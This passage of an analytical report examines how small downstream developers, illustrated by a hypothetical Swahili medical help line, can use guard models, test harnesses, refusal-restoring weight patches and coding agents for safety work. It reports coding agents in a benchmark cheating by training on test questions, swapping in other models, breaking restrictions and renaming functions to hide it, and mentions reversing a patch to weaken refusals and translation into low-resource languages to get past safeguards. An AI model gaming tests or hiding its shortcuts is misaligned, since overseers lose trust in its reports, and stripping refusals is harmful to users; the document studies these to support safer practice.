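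Cost is another obstacle to good documentation. Mamirov and colleagues explain that it needs dedicated staff, and that the information is often spread across separate engineering, safety and communications teams. Detailed reports may also reveal methods to competitors, and developers face little pressure to be thorough because readers cannot easily check what is missing. Such checks may be getting cheaper. Their automated system scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total, though it does not measure whether the information it finds is true.

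More disclosure could also backfire. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that privacy notices and nutrition labels often fail to inform people, crowd out more useful information and favour the better educated. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers. This is a fair reply for Airbnb, but less so for a small firm that has never designed a safety test. A short handover with a working script would probably help such a firm more than a long form. Developers may also report only flattering results. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits, and publishing the tests would also help because anyone could rerun them.

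Whether better documents would change what downstream developers do is still an open question, and Chae and colleagues propose controlled experiments to find out. However, better documents could save a lot of work. If Alibaba spent 100 working days on a handover for Qwen, and it saved one day of work for one in every hundred of the family's 170,000 derivatives, downstream developers would save 1,700 days, though Alibaba would do all the work of preparing it.

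## Safety tools supplied ready-made

The firm in Mombasa will get better handovers only if upstream developers choose to write them, but it can also get safety know-how that is already built into software (embodied knowledge). Guard models screen messages, test harnesses run evaluations, and patches restore refusals that a model has lost.

A guard model can save a lot of work. Mistral, a French company, trained its guard Shieldstral on about 54.1 million examples, according to *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026). The team rewrote many public datasets in a single format and used another language model to weed out wrong labels. A five-person firm could not repeat this and doesn't need to, but it still has to set the guard up, which takes some of the same judgement as writing a safety test.

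### From a policy to a blocked message

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the announcement of 4 August, presents a guard that accepts policies in plain language. The developer writes each rule as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this reply recommend a dose for a child without asking the child's weight?", and adds an instruction about the setting and how strict to be. Software then inserts the message to check. Shieldstral scores every token that could come next, and the software keeps only the scores for "yes" and "no". It turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

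s = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the two scores, and exp(z) is e to the power z. If "no" scores one point higher than "yes", s is 1 ÷ (1 + e), or about 0.27. The message passes at the default threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.25. Shieldstral produces only the number, so the firm has to write code that blocks the message, replaces it with the clinic's phone number or sends it to a nurse.

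Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, recommends either asking about each policy separately or listing several concerns and asking one broad question. Separate questions show which rule a message broke, but their false alarms add up. If each of ten questions wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless messages, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 18 per cent.

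The table compares Shieldstral with three other open-weight guards. Its last column gives Mistral's results on ToxicChat, a test set based on real queries to a chatbot. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful messages that the guard catches and the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Guard | Parameters | Whose policy it applies | Output | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 1.0 (Mistral) | 3 billion | The user's, as a question | A score from 0 to 1 | 84.1 |
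| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 or 120 billion | The user's, as a written policy | Reasoning, then a label | 79.8 (20 billion) |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (Alibaba) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Alibaba's | Safe, controversial or unsafe | 75.6 (8 billion) |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | Meta's | A label | 51.0 |

Llama Guard 4 always applies the list of harms that Meta trained it on, as *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) explains. Its low score may therefore partly reflect a different definition of harm, rather than a failure to detect the harms on that list. A developer who disagrees with Meta's definition would have to retrain the guard or choose another.

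Calvi and colleagues tested how well guards follow an unfamiliar policy by giving them pairs of harmful texts, only one of which broke the rule. For a rule about physical harm, one text might describe an assault and the other a kidnapping. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard did best, with an F1 of 94.1, and Shieldstral scored 91.3. Both scores are impressive, but language models wrote and checked the texts, and the categories were mostly broad, so the results are weak evidence of how well these guards would apply a rule on children's doses.

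OpenAI set a harder test, in which a guard had to label each text correctly under several policies at once. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model did this for 46.3 per cent of texts and the smaller one for 43.6 per cent. Such low scores can occur even when a guard is accurate on each policy. A guard that was right 92 per cent of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would do about as well as the smaller model. The results still suggest that a developer should not assume a guard will correctly apply every rule in a long list.

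### Choosing and writing the policy

A guard with fixed categories spares a beginner from writing a policy, but the categories may not fit the beginner's product. Qwen's model card lists nine, including violence, sexual content, self-harm, copyright violation and attempts to override the model's instructions. None of them covers a wrong dose of medicine, so the firm could install Qwen3Guard and see it block requests for weapons, yet have no protection against the harm that most worries the nurses.

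With Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard, the firm can write a rule about doses, but it has to think of the rule first and word it so that the guard model can apply it. A rule against wrong doses relies on the guard having learned the right dose, which a small model may not have. A rule against giving a dose without asking the child's weight is easier to apply, because the guard can check it from the conversation alone. Someone who understands both medicine and language models would probably see this at once, while the firm might learn it only after something goes wrong.

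OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this kind of guard when a subject is nuanced, when developers have too few examples to train a classifier, and when a good explanation matters more than speed. The clinic meets the first two conditions. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better, but only 3,000 unlabelled exchanges are available here. OpenAI developed the guard with ROOST, a non-profit that builds open safety tools. ROOST planned a community for people who use such models, which would give the firm somewhere to ask questions.

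Even fixed categories leave some decisions to the developer. Qwen3Guard marks content as controversial when its harmfulness depends on context, and the developer then has to decide whether to let it through. The documentation page *Qwen3Guard* describes how this works in a Mozilla.ai software library that gives different guards a common interface. If the library's strict setting is off, controversial messages pass. The library also fails a message if it cannot read the guard's verdict, a precaution that a beginner might not think of. Another page, *LlamaGuard*, covers Llama Guard 3 and 4. Because the guards share an interface, a developer can compare them without rewriting much code.

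The firm must also check that a guard works in Swahili, which is not among the twelve languages listed on Shieldstral's model card. It also needs somewhere to run the guard, since Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says the company offers no hosted version. The model fits in 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, about as much as the help line's own model needs before quantization. The firm could quantize the guard as well, but would then have to check that its scores had not shifted.

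### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a guard catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose also that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are harmless, which gives:

- harmful requests blocked: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- harmless requests blocked: 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998

On these 100,000 requests, the guard blocks about 22 harmless requests for each harmful one, so only 4.3 per cent of its alarms are correct and its F1 is about 8. The same guard would perform well on a test set in which half the requests were harmful, where 98 per cent of its alarms would be correct and its F1 would be about 94. Published F1 scores are therefore useful for comparing guards on the same test, but they do not predict how many patients a guard will turn away.

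Harmful requests may be more common on the help line. If there were 20 in every 10,000, the same guard would make about 11 false blocks for each true one. But false blocks affect some patients more than others. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 messages are harmless but look alarming because they ask about overdoses, opioids or similar subjects, and that the guard blocks 30 per cent of those and 0.5 per cent of the other harmless messages. It would still block about 2 per cent of harmless messages overall, but roughly three-quarters of the messages it wrongly blocked would be alarming-looking ones, such as the mother's question about paracetamol.

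Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. If a higher threshold cut the catch rate to 70 per cent and wrongful blocks to 0.2 per cent, the original 100,000 requests would produce 70 true blocks and about 200 false ones. The guard would miss 30 harmful requests instead of 10. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how the main model responds to those 20 extra requests. If it would refuse nearly all of them anyway, the change would allow little extra harm. The firm can find out by testing the model and guard together, but it could easily forget to do this if it thinks of the guard as a separate product.

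A second check can also reduce false blocks. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its slower reasoning model should examine. If a second guard with the same error rates examined only the 2,088 blocked requests, and its errors were independent of the first guard's, it would uphold 81 correct blocks and only about 40 false ones. In practice, the same alarming words will often cause both guards to block harmless requests. If the second guard upheld 30 per cent of the first one's false blocks, about 600 would remain, or about seven for each correct block.

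For a clinic, passing flagged messages to a nurse is probably better than blocking them. With 1,000 messages a day, the original guard would flag about 21, which a nurse could read in about half an hour. A company with a million users could not staff this, but the help line already has a qualified person there.

### Test harnesses and shared benchmarks

Developers can use a ready-made test harness for evaluation, just as they can use a ready-made guard for screening. Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute, divides a test into a dataset, a procedure for putting each question to the model, and a scorer, and it logs the answers. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming tool, can translate or disguise a request and send it again, or use a second model to press the target over several turns. An engineer who can write a training script could learn to run either fairly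 quickly.

These tools cover the steps that were already easiest to write down. They include graders, but the user still has to decide whether a grader can be trusted. When Han and Takahashi rescored their models' answers with only one of their three AI judges, a change that had improved safety could appear to have harmed it. Some replies that opened with a refusal also counted as harmful compliance. A user who accepted a harness's default grader and saw only the final score would miss both problems.

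AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, also supplies the questions and a grading scale. Its first version covered twelve kinds of hazard and rated systems from poor to excellent by comparison with reference models. MLCommons keeps many of the prompts secret to prevent developers from training on them, so a small firm testing on its own can use only the public practice prompts. A good grade would be reassuring about general hazards, but the firm would still need its own questions about medicines.

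Even with a test harness, the firm has to decide for itself when to test again. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that a language model's safety does not necessarily carry over to an agent built around it, and recommends testing the agent in the form people will use. If the firm later lets the help line search a database of medicines or book appointments, it should repeat its tests even though the weights have not changed. The study also warns against judging an agent safe because technical errors stopped it from completing a harmful task, since a more capable model may not make those errors.

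### Patches that restore refusals

A patch tries to repair the model itself. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, start with a safe chat model and a copy whose refusals they have deliberately weakened. They train a LoRA adapter on the weakened copy until it handles harmful requests like the original, using ordinary examples as well to keep it useful. They then keep the parts of the adapter in layers that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Anyone who has fine-tuned a model with the same architecture can add the result to their own changes:

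new weights = original weights + task changes + α × safety changes

The user adjusts only α, one number per layer, with a small set of safety examples. This step is nearly optional because the patch already embodies nearly all the safety knowledge. On one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the patch cut harmful compliance on one test set by 15.0 points with adjustment and 13.6 points without it.

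The team tested the patch on five models, each fine-tuned separately for four tasks. Fine-tuning raised average harmful compliance from 32.2 to 39.9 per cent, and the patch lowered it to 28.4 per cent, below its original level. Average task accuracy was 90.06 per cent before the patch and 90.12 per cent after it, but this small rise came from one model's gain of 5.9 points on news classification. Excluding that result, accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point, a loss most developers would accept.

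The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Wang and colleagues also had a different model judge a sample of the Qwen model's answers. It rated 80 of 2,400 answers (3.3 per cent) as harmful after the Qwen model was fine-tuned, whereas the main judge had put the rate at about 43 per cent. Both judges found fewer harmful answers with the patch, and the second judge's count fell to 11. However, their rates after fine-tuning differ more than tenfold, so they cannot both be measuring what a user would call harm.

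The experiments have other gaps that matter to the clinic. All four tasks were classification or short reasoning, the tests used single messages, and nobody measured over-refusal, though Wang and colleagues recommend checking for it. The gain also varied by model, from 21.5 points on a small Qwen model to 4.4 on an eight-billion-parameter Llama.

Han and Takahashi's patch needs no training. They feed harmful and harmless prompts to the upstream developer's chat model, average its internal activity for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, v, scaled to length 1. The patch changes a weight matrix W by:

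ΔW = λ × v × (vᵀW)

This strengthens the part of the layer's output that points along v, by a fifth when λ is 0.2. Finding the directions for a small model takes a minute or two on one processor, and the patch works on any derivative of the same model. The table shows the average change in points for each group of derivatives. The last row shows results for a coarser version, which uses one direction for the whole model at full strength.

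| Group | Safety | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, blunter version | +12.2 | −21.8 | −12.8 |

The small Llama models became much safer with few drawbacks, although the group includes Meta's plain version and at least two models built on it, where the patch added refusals rather than restoring them. The Qwen results are less encouraging. After the blunter patch, the small Qwen models accepted fewer than 5 per cent of the harmless test requests, which would make them useless for a help line, yet anyone who measured only safety would have chosen that patch.

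The averages also don't show that the milder patch left three Llama derivatives slightly worse overall, including Vikhr-Instruct, the Russian-language model. When Han and Takahashi recalculated that model's direction using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, its acceptance of harmless requests rose by 1.2 points instead of falling by 4.8. The fix therefore required someone who understood how the patch worked. The gains may also be smaller on other benchmarks, because the prompts used to define the directions came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts.

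Distribution is also difficult because anyone can reverse the sign of λ and use the patch to weaken refusals. Han and Takahashi therefore favour releasing such patches in stages after a misuse review. Their caution is understandable, but people already publish models with their refusals removed, and little-known firms would have the most trouble getting a restricted patch. Upstream developers could avoid much of the problem by publishing tested patches alongside their models.

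### AI agents that do the work

A coding agent could in principle use all these tools for the firm. It could read the evaluation guides, write the scripts, fine-tune the model, run the tests and explain the results, so the firm would have far less to learn.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code can do the fine-tuning, giving them a small base model and asking them to raise its score on a particular benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which reviews this work, reports substantial gains. But some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by swapping in a model that someone else had already trained to follow instructions. Others broke explicit restrictions once the instructions had dropped out of their working context. A few renamed functions to hide that they had trained on test questions.

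The more capable agents seemed better at finding such shortcuts, so newer models may not solve the problem. If the firm asked an agent to bring harmful compliance below 3 per cent, the agent might train the help line on the prompts used to measure it. The firm should keep its test prompts where the agent cannot read them, which few beginners would think to do. Swapping in an instruction-tuned model broke the benchmark's rules, but it would often be good advice for a small team because such models have usually been trained to refuse harmful requests.

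None of this shows whether an agent would check safety unprompted. *PostTrainBench* measured performance on the target benchmarks and left safety to future work. Its proposed follow-up would ask agents to do something harmful during training, such as inserting a hidden fault. That test is important, but the firm in Mombasa faces a more ordinary risk. It may ask an agent to improve the model's answers to patients, and the agent may do so without checking the model's refusals.

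A simple experiment could settle this. Researchers could give several agents the nurses' exchanges, ask only for accurate answers, and count how many agents test the model on both harmful and harmless requests before and after training. They could then repeat the task with one added sentence asking for a safety check. If agents ran sound tests only with the added sentence, developers would just need to learn what to ask for, which would be much easier to teach than statistics. If the tests were poor even then, someone would still need to know what a good test looks like.

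### What downloads reveal about use

Guard models are easy to find. In June 2026, the page for the smallest Qwen3Guard model showed 1,334,225 downloads in a month. Shieldstral's page showed 166 downloads one day after its release, which is far too early for a comparison.

The large figure is weak evidence that many developers use the guard. Hugging Face counts every request for certain files as a download, even one that only checks a file's details, according to its *Models Download Stats*. It also counts repeat downloads by the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. Forty-five automated systems that each checked the file 1,000 times a day would account for the whole total. Lambert and Brand note that automated systems inflate the figures for small models in particular, and this guard has only 0.6 billion parameters.

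Downloads can also understate use, because they exclude copies a company makes for itself. Still, Lambert and Brand found that downloads correlate strongly with other measures of use, so the figure is reasonable evidence that Qwen3Guard is popular compared with other guards, but much weaker evidence of how many teams run it.

Hugging Face sells publishers more detailed, anonymised logs, from which Alibaba could estimate the number of separate downloaders. That estimate would not show the choices that determine whether a guard helps. A team that installs Qwen3Guard with its default settings and a team that tests it on 600 local messages both appear as downloads. To find out whether tools spread faster than judgement, researchers would have to ask teams what they changed after installing the guard and examine the tests they ran.

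## How far the practices have spread among small teams

Nobody seems to have collected and assessed the tests that small teams run, so the best evidence comes from asking developers what they do. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 people who build software on ready-made models and surveyed 86 developers. They also took 874 incidents from a public database of AI-related harm and sorted them by type of failure.

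Most of these developers do some safety work. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing for safety. In the survey, testing averaged 3.07 on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). Collecting users' feedback about safety scored lowest, at 2.86, and about 13 per cent of respondents never did it.

The average of about 3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because very different kinds of work count as testing. One interviewee used an AI grader to look for invented facts, bias and harmful replies. Another rewrote questions about American life to suit a different culture. A third, checking for privacy leaks, sent the worst-scoring answers to a person, and a fourth picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Careful testing does not simply come with size, since the interviewee with the AI grader worked for a small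 organisation and the one who picked random questions worked for a large one.

The survey's questions match the practices that matter here only roughly:

| Practice | Closest question | Average (1–4) | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | Testing and evaluating safety | 3.07 | How many prompts, and whether anyone checked the grader |
| Safety evaluation | Building a test set | 3.01 | Whether the team wrote its own prompts |
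| Red-teaming | Testing for misuse | 2.94 | Whether anyone tried to break the model or just ran a list |
| Safety fine-tuning | Repeatedly improving the model and system | 3.04 | Whether the team retrained the model or reworded its instructions |
| Guard models | None | – | Seven of the 18 interviewees described filtering inputs or outputs |

The questionnaire omitted guard models because it covered only practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned. A score for filtering would have helped test whether ready-made tools spread faster than practices that require judgement. Asking about red-teaming by name might not have worked. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners define it in two main ways, depending on their training, so two people who answered yes could mean different things.

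Eight of the 18 interviewees trusted model suppliers to have followed good safety practice, often because of a company's reputation. That trust is reasonable for an unmodified model, but much less so after fine-tuning. Only five described reading up on a model's ethics or robustness, and three described examining training data. These counts are minimums, because interviewees may have done things that didn't come up in an hour's conversation.

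### How far to believe the answers

The interviewees are probably keener than the average developer. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users, of whom 17 (2.55 per cent) agreed to talk and 13 turned up. The other five interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. The team also approached members of the largest organisations first, so only five interviewees worked in small firms and three on open-source projects.

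Gao and colleagues started with 128 survey respondents from Prolific, a site that pays people to answer questionnaires, and kept 86 after removing those who lacked experience or could not convincingly describe a project. Nearly half of the 86 had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, which makes them a fair match for a firm like the one in Mombasa. But the published scores do not separate small firms from large ones, or language models from models for speech and images.

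People also overrate their own safety work. Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice* describes a survey of Australian organisations in which 58 per cent were confident in their human oversight of AI, but only 23 per cent had fully put it in place. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* concludes that the nearly 250 organisations that completed an online self-assessment do not overstate their progress. Yet they rated their ability at 5.9 out of 10 on average and scored only 44 out of 100 on the practices themselves. Just 20 per cent had robust processes for detecting unintended consequences, gradual changes in a model's behaviour and new risks once a system was in use.

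The incidents that Gao and colleagues sorted are more useful for checking developers' priorities than their practices. Half involved unreliable models, 32 per cent harmful or biased output, and 31 per cent careless or unintended use, which includes trusting a system too much. Developers rated careless use the least important of eight concerns, though they still gave it 4.21 out of 5. The incidents come from other people's products, including driverless cars that ran red lights, so they cannot show whether the developers in the survey test well. They do suggest a risk for the clinic's list, that a parent could follow a wrong dose without asking a nurse.

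### What makers write on their model cards

Model cards can be used to check how far the practices have spread without relying on anyone's memory. Before choosing derivatives for their audit, Han and Takahashi gathered 2,688 fine-tuned models and adapters descended from four small base models of one to two billion parameters. They also gathered derivatives of an eight-billion-parameter Llama base and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen base. A keyword filter kept cards that contained fine-tuning or safety terms, such as "lora" or "refusal". A language model was then used to answer four yes-or-no questions about what each remaining card documented.

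| Base | Derivatives | Passed the filter | Task | Method | Training data | Safety aim or measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small bases | 2,688 | 1,298 | 1,067 | 1,060 | 362 | 147 (5.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 1,878 | 2,085 | 815 | 324 (9.7%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 101 | 105 | 57 | 12 (9.1%) |

The filter probably missed few relevant cards, because a safety measure is hard to describe without any of the usual words. It may have missed some written in other languages.

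A bigger worry is that the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a fairly small model and may have misclassified cards. If it correctly identified 90 per cent of the cards that documented safety and misclassified 5 per cent of the others as doing so, only about 97 of the 1,298 cards would have documented safety. That is 3.6 per cent of all the small derivatives.

The safety column also includes models whose makers had removed refusals, because their cards discussed safety. Of the 19 derivatives Han and Takahashi went on to test, 11 had a safety note, and the makers of five of those 11 had set out to make the model refuse less. That proportion may not hold for the 147, but the share of derivatives whose makers documented an attempt to keep or improve safety must be below 5.5 per cent, unless the judge missed many cards.

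Even a perfect count of the cards would not measure how many developers do safety work. The firm in Mombasa might run 600 prompts and never mention them on its card, while the maker of the Aegis model claimed better safety awareness and reported no measurements. The judge could also count a stated safety aim, so a card could qualify even if the developer had run no tests. The count does establish that a derivative's page usually contains nothing about safety, so the next developer, such as the contractor in Dar es Salaam, can learn little from it.

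Makers of the small derivatives described their training method about seven times as often as they mentioned safety, so general laziness about documentation does not explain the lack of safety notes. The model family they started from also seems to matter. Safety notes appeared on 11 per cent of cards for Gemma derivatives and under 2 per cent of cards for derivatives of a small DeepSeek model. Gemma derivative makers may be copying from Google's relatively full cards, but Meta's cards are also full, and the figure for derivatives of its one-billion-parameter Llama was only 4.8 per cent.

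The score of 3.07 and the share of 5.5 per cent are compatible because they describe different people. The survey covers people who work in information technology and have built AI software, while Hugging Face also hosts students' exercises and abandoned experiments that nobody will deploy. Most plausibly, some kind of safety testing is common among professionals who ship products, testing good enough to detect moderate losses is much rarer, and hardly anyone passes the results on. The claim about detecting moderate losses is a judgement from the interviews, and a study of teams' test files could overturn it.

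### Small firms and large ones

Surveys that compare firms by size mostly ask about management. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) drew 351 responses, nearly all from organisations operating in the United States. The table gives the percentage of firms in each group that reported each measure.

| Measure | Up to 500 staff | 501–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on the use of AI | 55 | 81 | 77 |
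| Role or office for AI governance | 36 | 64 | 62 |
| Yearly training in safe AI | 41 | 79 | 59 |
| Plan for AI incidents | 36 | 62 | 51 |

Small firms trail medium-sized ones by at least 26 points on every measure, a gap too large to be chance even with only about a hundred small firms in the sample. The sample itself is less trustworthy, because Gradient Flow recruited through newsletters, partners and advertising, and a vendor sponsored the work. Its figure for small firms that monitor their AI systems is best ignored, since it appears as 9 per cent in one place and 29 per cent in another. A firm of 500 people may also be a poor guide to a five-person firm like the one in Mombasa.

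The largest firms did slightly worse than medium-sized ones on all four measures, so resources alone do not explain the differences. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) suggests that experience also matters. Organisations with 20 to 99 staff scored 40 out of 100, and those with 1,000 or more scored 47, a gap of 7 points. The gap was 12 points between organisations with less than four years' experience of AI, which scored 42, and those with more, which scored 54. Bigger organisations may also have started earlier, so the two effects could overlap. Still, Cohen and Levinthal would expect this pattern if prior knowledge matters more than headcount.

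*AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026), which draws on a more recent Australian government survey of at least 400 firms a month, reports that about half of the small and medium-sized firms using AI check its output before it affects customers. Most of these firms use AI without adapting a model, and checking a draft email is much easier than evaluating a system. When a help line replies to patients by itself, nobody can check each answer first.

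Even at a large company, many teams lack a proper way to evaluate their products. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Microsoft teams that build products on language models. Only 36.3 per cent had proper evaluation mechanisms, and manual testing took up 76.6 per cent of the effort. A five-person firm that also lacks such mechanisms is therefore not unusually careless.

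### What developers say stands in the way

Gao and colleagues asked respondents to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each of eleven difficulties was a challenge. The last column groups the difficulties by whether they mainly keep a team from knowing what to do, being able to do it, or wanting to do it.

| Difficulty | Score | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | 4.26 | Ability |
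| Poor documentation | 4.26 | Knowledge |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 4.21 | Knowledge |
| No good systems for monitoring | 4.20 | Ability |
| Models that are hard to interpret | 4.17 | Ability |
| Unreliable methods | 4.13 | Ability |
| Missing tests and benchmarks | 4.09 | Ability |
| Keeping track of a model after release | 4.08 | Ability |
| Unclear safety policies | 4.01 | Knowledge |
| Too little money or time | 4.00 | Ability, or willingness |
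| Safety that costs performance | 3.72 | Willingness |

The order means little, because people tend to agree when a questionnaire suggests that their work is hard. If answers varied by about 0.9 points between people, as is typical of such scales, each average has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. The top three, staff, documentation and knowledge, are therefore too close to rank, and only the trade-off with performance is clearly lower.

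The list can partly distinguish a lack of staff from a lack of knowledge, but it is poor at detecting a lack of interest. Gao and colleagues built it from what interviewees called challenges, and few people volunteer that they are not interested.

### Not knowing

Surveys can easily understate gaps in knowledge, because firms need some knowledge to notice them. In Gradient Flow's survey, 42 per cent of large firms named a lack of internal knowledge as an obstacle, a higher share than among small or medium-sized firms. This is probably because large firms have made enough progress to discover what they are missing, not because they know less. Among business leaders surveyed for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, gaps in knowledge and training were the most common obstacle to responsible AI, cited by 59 per cent in 2025, up from 51 per cent a year earlier. That rise could also reflect firms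 learning enough to notice their gaps.

*When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussion threads from the Hugging Face pages of 38 popular models. Bias and content moderation came up four times, compared with 121 times for getting a model to run, 72 for documentation, and 67 for training and fine-tuning.

Some of this difference comes from the method, since the team left out models whose forums consisted mainly of political argument. Developers may also take safety questions elsewhere. But the loss of a model's refusals is harder to notice than a failure to load, because it produces no error message and the model keeps answering. The firm in Mombasa could run its help line for a year without seeing any sign of a problem.

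Developers do discuss the kinds of security they already understand. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, used a trained classifier to find 312,868 posts about security among 2.2 million on Hugging Face and GitHub. Incompatible software components and unsafe ways of loading files were among the most frequent problems. Gao's respondents likewise scored two practices highest, ensuring the quality of their data (3.25 out of 4) and following security practices (3.24). Both are close to engineers' everyday work, where absorptive capacity should be greatest.

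### Not being able

Some teams know something is wrong but cannot fix it. When Nguyen and colleagues read 753 of the security posts closely, they found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution. Van der Maden and colleagues found much the same when they interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in organisations from start-ups to some of the largest American companies. The interviewees collected test results but could not turn them into improvements, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the documents the system retrieved or the model itself.

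Many of these teams relied on "vibe checks", trying the product and judging it by feel. Van der Maden and colleagues regard this as a sensible response to unpredictable models and want to make it more systematic. I agree that it is useful, because somebody who knows the users will notice things that a benchmark misses. But vibe checks work badly for rare faults. If a model carries out 5 per cent of harmful requests, someone who tries ten of them has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Most of the 19 teams also used models through a company's online service, so they did not have to check the effects of their own fine-tuning.

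Staff time is the most concrete limit. The estimates below, in working days, are for a firm like the one in Mombasa and include the nurses' time. The first column covers about 600 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, 90 new training examples and one round of red-teaming. The second covers a model update in which the firm reuses most of this material.

| Work | First release | Each later release |
|---|---|---|
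| Safety evaluation | 15–28 | 3–5 |
| Red-teaming | 9–13 | 5–9 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 7–11 | 3–4 |
| **Total** | **31–52** | **11–18** |

A team of five works about 105 days a month in total, so the first release would take a third to a half of its time for a month. With three updates in the same year, the total would be 64 to 106 days, or 6 to 10 per cent of the firm's working year. Most of the uncertainty is about how long the prompts would take to write.

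Public tests can save some of this work. Han and Takahashi's audit used 15 of them, totaling 12,538 prompts, including 2,137 harmless requests to detect over-refusal. An engineer could run several of these tests within a day or two and get a rough idea of how the model handles general hazards, though not how it handles questions about children's doses.

A team that cannot spare a month could do useful safety work in about six days. It could spend three days choosing risks and writing 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one. Running them on the model before and after fine-tuning would produce 400 answers, which two people could read in a day. The team could then spend a day red-teaming and a day fixing the worst faults. The prompt test would catch a large drop in refusals, but it would usually miss a rise in harmful compliance from 2 to 5 per cent.

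These costs burden small firms most because they barely depend on the number of customers. A clinic with a thousand patients needs as many prompts to detect that rise as a company with a million users, but has far less revenue to cover the cost. In the Stanford HAI data, 41 per cent of companies with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. Most companies with less than $1 billion expected to spend under $5 million, which may well be a larger share of their revenue.

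### Not wanting to

A firm that says it has no time for safety testing may mean that other work matters more. Six days is about half a per cent of the Mombasa firm's working year, so if it never sets them aside for testing, a shortage of staff is only part of the explanation. In Gradient Flow's survey, 54 per cent of small firms said that getting products to market quickly took priority over governance, and 40 per cent named a lack of budget. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, and the two reasons are hard to separate because a firm short of money has more reason to hurry.

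One of Gao's interviewees, who worked for a large organisation, described using disclaimers in the documentation to avoid responsibility for safety failures. The interviewee clearly knew that failures were possible, so a course on safety evaluation would probably change little in that case.

Other developers remove safeguards on purpose. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Hugging Face users published 3,471 original uncensored models between January 2024 and early March 2026. At least 1,055 accounts produced them, and 61 per cent of those accounts published only one. Other people then made 8,164 compressed copies.

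The originals made up about 0.13 per cent of the 2,669,509 public model repositories that *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted on the platform on 28 February 2026. That total includes image and speech models, so the share among language models must be higher. 10a Labs found its candidates by keyword and used a language model to classify them, but did not check the results against human judgements, so the true number of originals could be higher or lower.

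Users published about 89 such models a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. 10a Labs attributes the increase largely to automation, which removed the need for expert knowledge. This fits the prediction that know-how built into a tool spreads faster than skill, although in this case the know-how is for removing safeguards.

Some people may choose these models only because others refuse harmless questions, and a model with less over-refusal might remove that reason. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications using these models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. More guidance on safety testing would do nothing about the explicitly malicious applications.

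Deliberate removal of refusals also creates work for developers who want a safe product. A small team may choose a derivative because it scores well on a task and not notice that an earlier developer removed its refusals. If the team tests only after its own fine-tuning, it will probably blame its training data and spend days rewriting examples, when it would do better to start again from the upstream developer's chat model.

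## Developers in other languages and countries

A team in London that set aside six days for safety work could download English test prompts, a grader that works well in English and a guard model trained mostly on English. The firm in Mombasa can download them too, but it first has to test how well each works in Swahili. Then it has to write the test prompts that no English dataset contains, probably with fewer experienced people nearby to ask.

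### Harmful compliance across languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data, and the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

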